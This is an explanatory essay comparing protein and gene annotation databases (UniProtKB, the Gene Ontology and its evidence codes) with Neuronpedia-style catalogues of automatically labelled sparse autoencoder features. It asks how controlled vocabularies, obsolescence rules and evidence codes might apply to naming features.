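# Genome annotation databases as a model for cataloguing the features of neural networks

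## What do a gene database and a feature catalogue record?

A genome annotation database is a public record of what genes and proteins do. For each sequence, it stores annotations, which are statements about the gene or protein's function. Biologists consult them when they interpret a new genome or choose what to test next. The largest protein database holds about 200 million entries. Laboratories have studied only a small fraction of these proteins. Software has annotated most of the rest, largely by copying functions from similar proteins that have been studied.

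Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have started to build something similar. They split the internal activity of a trained language model into thousands or millions of components, called features, and give each one a short label describing what it is thought to represent. Here too, software writes most of the labels. Biologists have been building their databases for decades and have measured how often the automatic annotations are wrong, so these databases are an obvious place to look for practices to copy and mistakes to avoid. How far the comparison holds depends first on what the two kinds of record contain.

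### Genes, proteins and labels without experiments

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working product. The product is usually a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape and does a job such as speeding up a chemical reaction or carrying a signal. Some genes produce working RNA molecules instead, and biologists call both kinds of molecule "gene products".

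A protein's sequence is the order of its amino acids, written as a string with one letter for each kind of amino acid. Sequences in the reviewed part of the main protein database average 363 letters, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), and the longest, the mouse muscle protein titin, has 35,213. Because cells translate DNA into amino acids by a fixed code, a computer can predict a protein's sequence from a genome even if nobody has isolated the protein.

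Function is harder to determine, partly because the word covers several things. The Gene Ontology (GO), the vocabulary that most databases share, separates what a gene product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it contributes to. To study these experimentally, a biologist might purify the protein and measure the reaction it drives, or disable the gene and observe what goes wrong. These experiments are slow and cover one protein at a time, while sequencing a genome yields thousands of genes at once.

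Two gene or protein sequences are homologous if they descend from a common ancestor. Biologists usually infer this from their similarity, since long sequences rarely resemble each other closely by chance. Homologous proteins often have the same function, so a database can copy the function of a studied protein to its unstudied relatives, a step known as annotation transfer. The copied function is sometimes wrong, because after a gene duplicates, one copy can take on a new function while its sequence still looks much like the other's.

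### The two parts of UniProtKB

The UniProt Knowledgebase (UniProtKB), which three bioinformatics institutes in Europe and the United States run together, holds most protein annotations. Expert curators evaluate each entry in its reviewed part, Swiss-Prot, and software annotates the unreviewed part, TrEMBL. The release of 28 January 2026 had 574,627 entries in Swiss-Prot and 202,556,314 in TrEMBL, or about 350 unreviewed entries for each reviewed one (UniProt, 2026).

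*UniProt: the Universal Protein Knowledgebase in 2025* (UniProt Consortium, 2024) gives an example of a curator's work. Biologists knew that the human enzyme BLVRB, entry P30043, helps break down fetal heme, the iron-bearing component of blood, in the liver. A new paper then reported that BLVRB also attaches nitric oxide groups to some other proteins, including the insulin receptor, and so inhibits insulin signalling. Curators read the paper, wrote a plain-language summary, and added GO terms and machine-readable descriptions of the reactions. They also updated the entries of the proteins that BLVRB modifies.

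"Reviewed" means that a curator has checked the entry, not that anyone has run an experiment on that particular protein. Swiss-Prot grades the evidence that each protein exists. In release 2026_04, Expasy counted 21.2% of entries with evidence from the protein itself and 66.9% for proteins whose existence curators infer from homology. These grades concern existence, not function, but they give a fair idea of how much the reviewed entries rely on inference.

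TrEMBL uses rules to annotate proteins. Software sorts proteins into families by patterns in their sequences. If curators have written a rule for a family, the software copies experimentally verified properties to the family's unstudied members: a name, a catalytic activity, a pathway, a place in the cell. *UniRule* (2020), which describes this system, forecast that TrEMBL, then at 178 million records, would double every 18 months. At that rate it would have reached about 2.8 billion by 2026. It grew by about 14% instead, because UniProt began to leave out near-identical genomes, not because sequencing slowed down. UniProt (2025) announced that it would go further and keep unreviewed proteins mostly from "reference proteomes", the protein sets it selects to represent each group of related genomes. It first scheduled the change for release 2026_01; a UniProt webinar notice put it after the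 first half of 2026. A count of TrEMBL entries therefore depends partly on editorial policy and should be given with its date.

Each GO annotation pairs a gene product, in UniProtKB or elsewhere, with a term from a shared vocabulary and carries a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Each term has a permanent identifier and a definition, and describes a function, location or process. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) reports 38,560 terms and 8,883,119 annotations, covering 1,703,116 gene products from 5,557 species. The release of 19 June has 38,263 terms and 14,736,040 annotations but only 171 species, according to Gene Ontology's *Important: File URLs and Names Have Changed* (2026). GO reorganised its annotation files in that release and did not explain the drop in species, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend.

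*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations as of July 2025, drawn from over 185,000 publications. This count excludes annotations that record only that one protein binds another. It is about an eighth of the March 2026 total and a thirteenth of the June total. Experimental coverage is much higher than average in well-studied species. In humans, 68% of protein-coding genes have experimentally supported GO annotations.

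### From neurons to labelled features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activity, which the model uses to predict the next token. The obvious things to catalogue are neurons, the individual units whose values make up part of that activity. A researcher can collect the texts on which a neuron is most active and try to name what they have in common.

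In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's real activity, with 1 as a perfect match. Most scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000, about one in 300, reached 0.8. This was partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so no short label can be right. The explanations also covered only what activates a neuron, not what effect it then has. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or might count sentences.

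A sparse autoencoder replaces the neuron with a better unit. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity of the large one. Call the list of numbers at one token x. The autoencoder computes a strength f for each of its own units, and any strength below a threshold becomes zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, and each d is a fixed direction belonging to one unit, given as a list of numbers as long as x. Training rewards the autoencoder for a close reconstruction and penalises it for using many units at once, so it learns directions that it can combine a few at a time. Each unit with its direction is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. One public dictionary for layer 17 of Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features for a list of 4,096 numbers, eight times as many. The hope is that concepts that had to share neurons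 can then have a unit each, and many features do look far cleaner than neurons.

A dictionary comes without names. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described in July 2024 how software can supply them.

The software first runs a large body of text through the model and records where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, it uses these records to pick a sample of passages and marks the tokens on which the feature was active. In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", and most readers would guess that the feature responds to English idioms. The software then gives the marked passages to a language model and instructs it to look for what the marked tokens share. Its answer, usually one line, becomes the label.

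When the model wrote labels from only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were too narrow. EleutherAI got better labels by sampling passages across the feature's whole range of activity.

The software can also give the labelling model a list of the tokens that a feature promotes. These are the tokens that score highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the matrix that the network uses to turn its final activity into scores for the next token. This calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, so the list is a rough guide for a feature in the middle of the network, though sometimes it is the only guide. One feature that EleutherAI examined was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it promoted the tokens "her", "she" and "herself".

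Feature labels are cheap to produce. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that labelling a million features would cost $160 with the small model GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### One entry of each kind

The main public catalogue of features is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin created. It hosts dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Fudan University's OpenMOSS team and many individual researchers. In October 2026 it offered a search over about 50 million "latents/vectors" ("latent" is another word for feature). The number of sparse autoencoder features must be somewhat lower, because the total includes directions that researchers found by other methods.

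Each feature has its own page. The page for feature 15291 in the layer 17 dictionary of Llama 3.1 8B is typical and contrasts usefully with the reviewed entry for BLVRB.

| Field | BLVRB in Swiss-Prot | Feature 15291 on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | P30043 | 15291, within the dictionary "17-llamascope-res-32k" |
| Object | A human enzyme | One direction in the activity after layer 17 |
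| Statement of function | Helps to break down fetal heme; attaches nitric oxide groups to other proteins and so inhibits insulin signalling | "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models" |
| Shared vocabulary | GO terms, plus standard names for reactions and chemicals | None; the label is free text |
| Author of the statement | A UniProt curator | The model gpt-4o-mini, which a bot set to work |
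| Recorded basis | Published experiments | The name of the labelling method, promoted and suppressed tokens, and how often the feature is active |
| Links to other entries | The proteins that BLVRB modifies | Features with similar directions |
| Outside input | Researchers can submit publications, which a curator reviews | A comment box, empty so far |

The identifiers look alike, but P30043 stands for a protein that exists in human cells whether or not anyone catalogues it, while 15291 is a position in one dictionary. If the OpenMOSS team trained a new dictionary on the same layer, 15291 would mean something else.

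The frequency field has no real counterpart in a protein entry. Feature 15291 is active on 0.012% of tokens, about one in 8,300. Neuronpedia builds the page from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about three million tokens in all. At a rate of 0.012%, the feature would be active on fewer than 400 of them, and whoever writes the label has little other evidence.

The promoted tokens provide a partial check on the label. The top of the list is "Explanation", "explanations", "explain" and "understandable", with "output" and "ranked" further down. These fit the first half of the label well, but nothing near the top points to machine learning in particular, and a feature for explanations of any kind could have produced much the same list. The passages that gpt-4o-mini worked from may well have been about machine learning, which would justify the narrower label, but gpt-4o-mini gave no reasons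 for choosing it.

A feature with an automatic label is perhaps closer to a TrEMBL entry than to a Swiss-Prot one, because software wrote both and nobody reviewed either. The evidence behind them differs, though. When a rule assigns a function to a TrEMBL protein, the evidence comes from an experiment on a different protein. A feature's label is based on observations of the feature itself, but only of when it is active, and in most cases nobody has changed its activity to find out what it does.

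Neither field can expect to annotate all its entries by hand. In 2014, *UniProt: a hub for protein information* reported that for every protein with an experimental characterisation, many hundreds would never get one. Most TrEMBL records will also never be characterised experimentally, according to *UniRule*, because they come from genome predictions that no laboratory will follow up. For features, a person who spent one minute on each of Neuronpedia's 50 million searchable entries, working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 400 years.

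The main obstacle to testing is somewhat different for features, though. A protein experiment requires the protein and an assay suited to its suspected function. Intervening on a feature means raising or lowering its activity and observing the change in the model's output. This requires only a computer, and Neuronpedia has a tool for it. The difficulty is knowing which change in the output would count for or against a label like the one on feature 15291.

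## How does the Gene Ontology name functions, and could features be named the same way?

The label on feature 15291, "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models", comes with no definition. Another labelling model might have written "explanations of AI systems" for the same feature, and a reader could not tell whether the two labels meant the same thing. Gene databases had the same problem. An older version of the Gene Ontology (GO) website gave the example that one database might describe a group of molecules as involved in "translation" and another in "protein synthesis", and a computer searching both would miss the match. GO addressed this by defining each function once and having every contributing database use the same list of terms.

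### The parts of a term

Every GO term has five required parts, according to Gene Ontology's overview of the vocabulary: an identifier, such as GO:0005739; a readable name, in this case "mitochondrion"; a place in one of three branches, called aspects; a definition with references to its sources; and relations to other terms.

A GO term's identifier is tied to its definition rather than its name. GO Wiki's *Guidelines for GO textual definitions* illustrates this with an imaginary term, "mouse", defined as a small furry mammal. If GO's editors rename it "Mus musculus" and keep the definition, the identifier stays the same. If they redefine "mouse" as a piece of computer equipment, they have to retire the old identifier and issue a new one. Old annotations therefore keep their meaning, because they point to the identifier and not to the word.

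Editors try to write each definition in the form "an A that B", where A is a broader term and B distinguishes this term from the others under A. A spindle microtubule, for example, is a microtubule that is part of the spindle (the structure that separates chromosomes when a cell divides) and is anchored at one of the spindle's poles. Under the guideline, a definition should fit everything under the term and nothing else. The label on feature 15291 could not meet that standard, because "concepts related to" sets no clear limit on what the label covers.

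Terms can have synonyms, and editors mark how closely each one fits. "Ornithine cycle" is an exact synonym of "urea cycle", while "cell division" is a broader synonym of "cytokinesis". A biologist can therefore search for the word she knows and find the shared term.

GO divides function into three aspects, called molecular function, cellular component (the location) and biological process. Names of molecular functions usually end in "activity", as in "transporter activity", to distinguish the action from the protein that performs it. Cellular components include stable protein complexes as well as places such as the plasma membrane. A biological process can be as broad as DNA repair.

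Each aspect has its own top-level term, or root. A term can be part of a term in another aspect, but never a subtype of one. For example, the molecular function "cyclin-dependent protein kinase activity" is part of the process "regulation of cell cycle". In July 2025 GO had 25,699 process terms, 10,155 molecular function terms and 4,052 component terms.

### One term and its neighbours

Transcription is the copying of a gene's DNA into RNA. Proteins called transcription factors control it by attaching to DNA near a gene, and GO calls this function "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" (GO:0003700). According to the *CV Term Report* (2026) from FlyBase, the database of fruit-fly genes, a gene product with this function must bind selectively to a specific sequence of double-stranded DNA inside a control region, and by doing so modulate the transcription of a set of genes. The term's parent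 is "transcription regulator activity", which PomBase's *GO molecular function ontology term* defines as controlling the rate, timing or magnitude of transcription by any means. The root term, "molecular_function", is above that.

More specific terms lie below it, and the table follows one path down through them. The record counts come from FlyBase's March 2026 release and include everything annotated to terms further down. The right-hand column illustrates where a curator might stop, based on the definitions.

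| Term | Fly records | What a curator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription regulator activity | – | The protein acts directly on transcription; nobody knows whether it binds DNA |
| DNA-binding transcription factor activity | 621 | It binds a specific DNA sequence in a control region and modulates the genes there |
| The same, RNA polymerase II-specific | 498 | Those genes are ones that RNA polymerase II copies, the enzyme that transcribes protein-coding genes in animals |
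| DNA-binding transcription activator activity, RNA polymerase II-specific | 108 | Binding makes transcription go up |

The bottom term has two parents because it is both a kind of activator activity and a kind of polymerase II-specific activity. GO allows any term to have more than one parent, so the vocabulary is a graph rather than a tree.

Under the rules in Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, a gene product with a given function also has every function above it in the graph along "is a" and "part of" relations. One annotation to the bottom term therefore implies five others: its two parents, GO:0003700, "transcription regulator activity" and the root. A search for transcription factors also finds the activators, even if they are annotated only to the bottom term.

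This is also why a curator can choose a general term without making a mistake. If an experiment shows that a protein binds a control sequence and alters transcription, but not which polymerase is involved, GO:0003700 is the right term. The annotation is true but incomplete, and a curator can make it more specific after a later paper. FlyBase has 294 genes annotated to GO:0003700 itself, though some may also have more specific annotations.

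The same term comes with a warning for curators, reproduced in Virtual Fly Brain's *DNA-binding transcription factor activity [GO_0003700]*. If a protein has an enzymatic activity and no known DNA-binding domain, the curator should consider "transcription coregulator activity" instead. Curators should also take special care with zinc fingers and two other structural parts that often bind DNA, since only some of the proteins that contain them bind control regions directly. A zinc finger alone is therefore not enough evidence to annotate a protein as a transcription factor.

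If a curator searches the literature thoroughly and finds no sign of what a gene product does, she annotates it to the root term, with a code meaning that no data exist. If a gene has no annotation, perhaps nobody has looked. The Gene Ontology Consortium tells users to treat any missing annotation as a missing record, not as evidence that the function is absent.

### Recording what a protein does not do

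A missing GO annotation does not show that a function is absent, so curators record known absences by attaching the qualifier NOT to an annotation. Usually the protein looks like an enzyme but is not one. For example, its sequence may resemble that of a known kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules), but a laboratory has shown that it cannot carry out the reaction, or the sequence has lost the essential active site. Curators use NOT only where somebody might reasonably expect the function, and not when an experiment merely failed to give a clear result. If two papers contradict each other and the matter is unsettled, the positive annotation and the NOT annotation can both remain.

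A NOT annotation passes down the graph to more specific terms, the opposite direction from ordinary annotations. A protein that is not a protein kinase is not a serine/threonine kinase either, but it may still be some other enzyme.

The Alliance of Genome Resources, a joint project of the databases for the main laboratory organisms, counted fewer than 11,000 annotations with the NOT qualifier among 7,655,937, or at most about one in 700. They are still useful because they mark cases where copying an annotation from a similar gene would be wrong, and automated methods can check them before assigning a term. But a program that ignores the qualifier column will treat "does not do this" as "does this", so the Alliance recommends filtering these annotations out of statistical analyses.

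A feature catalogue could use something similar. Suppose a researcher raised the activity of feature 15291 and found that the model talked about machine learning no more than before. She could now report that in a comment on the feature's Neuronpedia page, but a program collecting labels would probably not read it.

### Short versions of a long vocabulary

GO's nearly 40,000 terms are too many for some purposes, such as describing a whole genome on one page. GO therefore publishes subsets of broad terms, also called slims, which Gene Ontology's *GO subsets* describes. A script maps each detailed annotation up the graph to the nearest terms in the subset, so nobody has to annotate a gene twice. GO maintains a general subset, and groups that work on yeast, plants, mice and flies maintain their own.

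GO also keeps two lists of terms for curators to avoid. One contains terms such as "metabolic process", which are useful for grouping but too vague to be informative about a gene. The other gives curators advance notice of terms that the editors plan to retire. Only the first has an obvious use for features today, because labellers can write vague labels such as "various words and punctuation". A catalogue with a controlled vocabulary would soon need the second too.

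### Retiring a tenth of the vocabulary

GO's editors change the vocabulary constantly. Between the releases of November 2022 and July 2025 they added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. The changes fell very unevenly across the three aspects:

| Aspect | Added | Retired | Terms in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 359 | 1,483 | 10,155 |
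| Cellular component | 103 | 90 | 4,052 |
| Biological process | 306 | 2,600 | 25,699 |
| Total | 768 | 4,173 | 39,906 |

The pruning has gone on since then, as the June 2026 release has about 1,600 fewer terms than the one of July 2025.

Some of the retired terms described the result of an experiment rather than a function. "Negative regulation of necrotic cell death", for example, described what biologists saw after disturbing a gene. Others duplicated each other, with one term naming a molecular function and another naming the same thing as a process. Still others packed several facts into one name, as in "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". Curators can now express those facts by linking simpler terms in GO's causal models, which a later section covers. Editors also retired terms for steps inside a single reaction, and for reactions on substances that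 no known enzyme acts on in nature.

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) describes similar removals of terms in the two years before that, and its cases show how such terms get into a vocabulary. "Rubidium ion transport" existed because laboratories use rubidium as a tracer for potassium. Cells have no use for rubidium, so the term described the assay. "Urea homeostasis" existed because doctors measure urea in the blood, but that measurement reflects how well the kidneys work. Seven terms mentioned interleukin-14, a signalling protein that one group had reported in 1993. A correction in 1996 showed that the group had misread which stretch of DNA coded for a protein, but the ontology still contained the terms more than twenty years later.

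As with rubidium, a feature's label can mistakenly describe the passages that the labelling model saw instead of the feature. If most of the text that activated feature 15291 came from computer science papers, its label, "machine learning", may describe the text that Neuronpedia used.

When GO editors retire a term, they keep its identifier and definition, mark it obsolete, remove its relations to other terms, and add a comment giving the reason. Since 2022 they have stopped merging terms. If a retired term has a direct successor, they record the successor in the "replaced_by" field, which a program can follow. If there is no single successor, curators review the old annotations by hand and move them to another term if they can.

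That review takes a lot of work. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and cells attach small chemical groups to them to switch genes on and off. GO used to have terms such as "methylated histone binding", which did not distinguish between proteins that add a chemical group, remove it, or recognise it and pass the signal on. When the editors replaced these and related terms with ones that do, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations.

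Binding terms had accumulated because they were easy to justify. *The Gene Ontology Resource*, an earlier account of the vocabulary, points out that a curator often needed only a single experiment to support one. The human protein CDK1 could have separate annotations for binding cyclin, binding ATP (the cell's energy carrier), binding protein, and attaching phosphate groups to two kinds of amino acid. These are all true, but a reader would have to combine them to work out what the protein does, which the single term "cyclin-dependent protein serine/threonine kinase activity" describes.

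Under GO's guideline, editors should be conservative about retiring terms, because annotations, other vocabularies and published analyses depend on them. GO still lost a tenth of its vocabulary in under three years, which does not look conservative, although much of what it lost was redundant. GO now asks researchers to cite the exact release they used, because the same list of genes can give different results a year later.

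### Features that share a label

Feature catalogues have no such system. Each label is a separate piece of text, and McCann has measured how this affects a set of labels.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied labels that researchers had written by hand for features of two language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. He uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where one label fits several features. Among 722 features he found only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

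He also calculated how much a label tells a reader about which feature it belongs to. Picking one item out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, or nine to ten yes-or-no answers. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The numbers come from a single-author preprint and do not quite add up, since 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, less one duplicate, would make 746. A more important limitation is that the sample covers a narrow range of subjects. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so labels for features drawn at random from a dictionary would probably collide less. McCann expects automated labels to collide more than human ones, but he did not test any automated ones.

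Collision may not be a fault, either. GO terms are meant to be shared. Hundreds of fly genes share GO:0003700 without confusion, because each gene has its own identifier and the term only describes it. As a correction that takes little compute, McCann proposes dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which would cut the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. Applied to genes, this would penalize the most useful terms in the vocabulary. His other proposal is better. Given two features that are active on similar text, a judge, usually a language model, uses the label of one to pick out the passages that activate it and not the other. He estimates that this would take about 32 times as much compute as ordinary scoring, and he has not run it.

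Shared labels cause problems when a researcher treats a label as if it identified a single feature. A claim that a model "uses the plural-noun feature" could refer to any of 101 features. Free text makes the problem worse in a way McCann's count doesn't capture. His list has "promotes plural verbs" on 18 features, "predicts plural verbs" on 14 and "promotes plural verb forms" on 9. These look like one idea in three wordings. A controlled vocabulary would use one term for all 41 features and list the other wordings as synonyms.

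The hand-written corpus also includes optional notes, which contain detail that the labels lack. Some "plural nouns" features were mainly active in algebra, some in scientific text, and some in several languages. In GO's scheme, each of these kinds would have its own more specific term under "plural nouns", and a search for the broad term would still find them all.

### Do dictionaries contain hierarchies of their own?

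If features already fell into parents and children, a vocabulary could copy that structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in models that process images. They trained six types of sparse autoencoder on the activity of three models. For five of the types, they built the hierarchy after training, based on which features were active together. They counted a general feature as the parent of a specific one if it was usually active whenever the specific one was. They used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it.

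A standard autoencoder did produce sensible groups. About a third of its features had a place in the graph, and the children of one parent tended to resemble each other. But the graphs were shallow, mostly two levels deep. Only the "Matryoshka" autoencoder produced much deeper ones. It is trained to give a usable reconstruction from a few active features and better ones as more become available. The sixth type had a built-in hierarchy, but its child features were no more specific than their parents.

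The main difficulty is how parent features behave. In GO, whatever is true of a child term is also true of its parent. An image of a tennis racket should likewise activate a "tennis" feature as well as a "tennis racket" feature. Often the "tennis" feature does not activate, or activates only weakly, because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, and a racket feature that already contains the tennis part makes the "tennis" feature redundant. Interpretability researchers call this absorption. Grandien and colleagues found a hard form, where the parent does not activate, and a softer one, where the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

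A feature labelled "tennis" may really be active on tennis except where rackets are visible. The label can go in a graph of terms, but nobody can infer from the graph that the parent feature will be active whenever the child is. Any hierarchy would have to relate the meanings, and the activity of particular features would have to be measured. Grandien and colleagues worked with images, and this may happen more or less often in language models, though the pressure towards few active features is the same.

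Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, started from the other end, with a hierarchy that people had already made. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the classes come from WordNet, a database of English concepts arranged from general to specific. For each feature of DINOv2, an image model, they listed the classes that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet concept containing them all. The feature's coverage is then

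coverage = classes that activate the feature ÷ all ImageNet classes under that concept

A feature active on eight of ten classes of some kind of animal would score 0.8.

Of 491,520 features across all 40 layers, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the original model's 61,440 units. In layer 36, 90 features exactly matched a group of two or more classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Dictionaries can therefore recover some categories that people use, and do so more often than chance would.

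It is still about one feature in a thousand. The measure is strict in that one stray class can ruin a feature's score, but it also automatically gives a perfect score to any feature active on a single class. A feature could also have a clear meaning that WordNet has no category for, such as a pencil-sketch style. Still, the figure suggests that a ready-made hierarchy would cover very few features. Many branches of GO instead grew as curators found functions with no term and requested one, and editors tidied up afterwards.

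### An illustration: three aspects for features

The labels in McCann's list mix two kinds of statement. "Plural nouns" describes the text on which a feature is active, while "promotes singular verbs" describes its effect on the model's next word. A feature could have both properties, but a labeller writing free text picks one. The scheme below is only a sketch of how GO's separation might apply to features, with feature 15291 as the example.

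| Aspect | What it records | Feature 15291 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The input on which the feature is active | Text about explaining or interpreting something; "machine learning" awaits a check |
| Effect | What changes in the output when the feature's activity changes | By calculation, promotes "explain" and similar tokens; no intervention on record |
| Location | The model, layer and dictionary | Llama 3.1 8B, after layer 17, "17-llamascope-res-32k" |

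The match with GO is loose. Location corresponds well to cellular component, but activation and effect are more like two halves of a molecular function, and a biological process would correspond to a circuit of many features. An activation term alone has the same weakness as the old binding terms, because one kind of observation is enough to justify it and it describes only part of what the feature does.

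Even so, the columns would help. McCann found that 60 of the 106 labels shared by more than one feature spanned at least two layers, so recording the location would distinguish many features that have the same label. An empty effect field would show that nobody had tested the feature. The first row would use only the general term "explanation or interpretation". "Explanation of machine learning models" might become a child of that term once somebody has compared the feature's activity on explanations of cooking, law and physics.

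A defined term, unlike a feature's number, would also carry over to a new dictionary. GO's terms apply to any species, so a biologist can look up the yeast genes that share a human gene's function. If the old and new dictionaries both used a term for plural nouns, researchers could at least compare the dictionaries.

### Features that match no human concept

A vocabulary made by people may lack words for what a network has learned. Grandien and colleagues found mild examples in CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with captions. One feature had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables beneath it, and another grouped angels with birds.

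Both were easy to define once somebody had looked. The first covers things that English speakers call a pool, and the second probably covers wings and feathers. Nobody would have put either category in a vocabulary beforehand, but a term can be unfamiliar as long as people can apply its definition. Biology keeps producing categories that nobody could have listed when GO began. For example, GO recently added "molecular condensate scaffold activity" for proteins that start the formation of droplet-like compartments in cells, after biologists came to understand these compartments better.

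A vocabulary can do damage in the harder cases that remain. Cameron, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), who build vocabularies for infectious disease data, warn in *10 Simple Rules for Improving Your Standardized Fields and Terms* that people who cannot find a suitable term often force their data into an unsuitable one. A language model choosing from a fixed list would presumably do the same, and its mistakes would look tidier than free text. GO guards against this by letting curators use the root term with a "no data" code to record that they looked and found nothing they could name.

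If labellers could leave a feature at the root, the share left there would roughly measure how much of a model people cannot yet describe. Free-text labelling hides this share, because a language model that has to label every feature will nearly always produce a label. The measure would be rough because a feature left at the root might be noise from the autoencoder's training or something real that nobody has the words for, and the code alone would not distinguish the two.

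## How do evidence codes show why a label is believed?

Gene Ontology (GO) has 26 evidence codes, including one for "no data", each abbreviated to two or three letters. According to GO, its quality rules require every annotation to have a code and at least one reference, and bar annotations that cite retracted papers.

*A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* (Balakrishnan, Harris and colleagues, 2013) reproduces a typical record. Curators at the mouse genome database had read a paper on a protein called Cadps and concluded that the protein does not take part in exocytosis, the process by which a cell releases material through its outer membrane. Their annotation pairs Cadps with the term for exocytosis and the qualifier NOT, and gives the paper's identifier as the reference. The evidence code is IMP, "Inferred from Mutant Phenotype", because the evidence came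 from mice with an altered gene. The "with/from" field identifies the altered version of the gene. The record also includes the date (2 February 2006), the database that made it and the cell types in the experiment. A reader who doubts the claim can look up the paper and see which mutant and cell types the evidence came from.

### The groups of codes

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* currently lists six groups of codes. The table gives an example from each, with the high-throughput codes on a separate row, although GO counts them as experimental.

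| Group | Example code | Example annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | IDA, Inferred from Direct Assay | The mouse protein Actn1 binds actin filaments, because a laboratory tested the binding |
| High-throughput experimental | HDA, Inferred from High Throughput Direct Assay | A protein is in a cell compartment, because it turned up in a survey of everything there |
| Phylogenetic | IBA, Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor | ATP6V1C2 has a function that a curator assigned to an ancestral gene in its family tree |
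| Computational analysis | ISS, Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity | A protein modifies the amino acid tyrosine, because a similar protein does |
| Author statement | TAS, Traceable Author Statement | A protein has a function, because a paper's introduction credits the finding to an earlier paper |
| Curator statement | IC, Inferred by Curator | A transcription factor is in the nucleus, because that is where transcription happens |
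| Electronic | IEA, Inferred from Electronic Annotation | A protein has a function, because software matched its sequence to a family pattern |

An experimental code means that the cited paper reported a physical test of the gene or its product. Whether a test is direct depends on the claim it supports. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Inferred from Direct Assay (IDA)* gives the example of biologists breaking cells open, separating the parts, and finding a protein in the nuclear portion. This is a direct assay of the protein's location, but for a claim about its function or process, it might count only as evidence of a physical interaction.

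IMP covers experiments in which biologists disable or alter a gene and see what changes. These experiments can mislead because the change may be several steps removed from the gene's own job. Balakrishnan and colleagues give an example from yeast. Most yeast genes for ribosomal proteins, which the cell needs to make other proteins, contain introns. The cell has to cut these stretches out of the RNA copy before using it, which is called splicing. A yeast cell with a broken splicing gene therefore makes proteins badly, but curators should not annotate that gene to "translation".

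IEP, "Inferred from Expression Pattern", is probably the weakest experimental code. It covers evidence that a gene becomes more or less active under some condition, such as heat. Curators may use IEP only for biological processes, and they may choose not to annotate from such data at all, because a change in a gene's activity does not show that the gene contributes to the response.

High-throughput experiments test hundreds or thousands of proteins at once. In a common type, biologists purify one part of a cell and identify its proteins with a mass spectrometer, but proteins from other parts tend to contaminate the sample. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Inferred from High Throughput Direct Assay (HDA)* tells curators to use the separate HDA code for large compartments because some error is unavoidable. Ideally, the experimental paper should also report a false discovery rate below 1% and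 identify each protein from at least two distinct fragments. Large microscopy surveys often include small experiments to validate their method, and curators can also annotate these with IDA if they are independent experiments rather than examples picked from the survey as illustrations.

The tyrosine example in the table shows only one of the two annotations a curator could record. Suppose researchers infer from sequence similarity that a protein attaches phosphate groups to three amino acids, serine, threonine and tyrosine, but test only the first two in experiments. The curator annotates the protein to "protein serine/threonine kinase activity" with an experimental code, and can add a second annotation, to the term that includes tyrosine, with the code ISS. Readers can then see which part of the claim was tested in the laboratory.

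GO now strongly discourages TAS. In the project's early years, curators could quickly and easily collect many annotations from statements in papers, but they are replacing these with annotations to the original experiments. Curators should also not annotate from speculation in a paper's discussion section.

IEA is the only code for annotations that no curator has reviewed individually. Most IEA annotations come from three methods. The largest, InterPro2GO, works much like the rules for TrEMBL. Curators link a family's sequence pattern to a GO term once, and software gives the term to every protein that matches. Another method converts UniProt's keywords and enzyme numbers into GO terms. The third copies experimental annotations from a gene to its single counterpart in a related animal or plant species. According to GO, users generally cannot trace an IEA annotation to an experiment.

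### The reference and the with/from field

The reference is usually a paper. When a curator works from sequences instead, she cites a "GO reference", a short public description of the method. For example, GO_REF:0000024 describes how curators transfer a function between similar genes after checking the match themselves.

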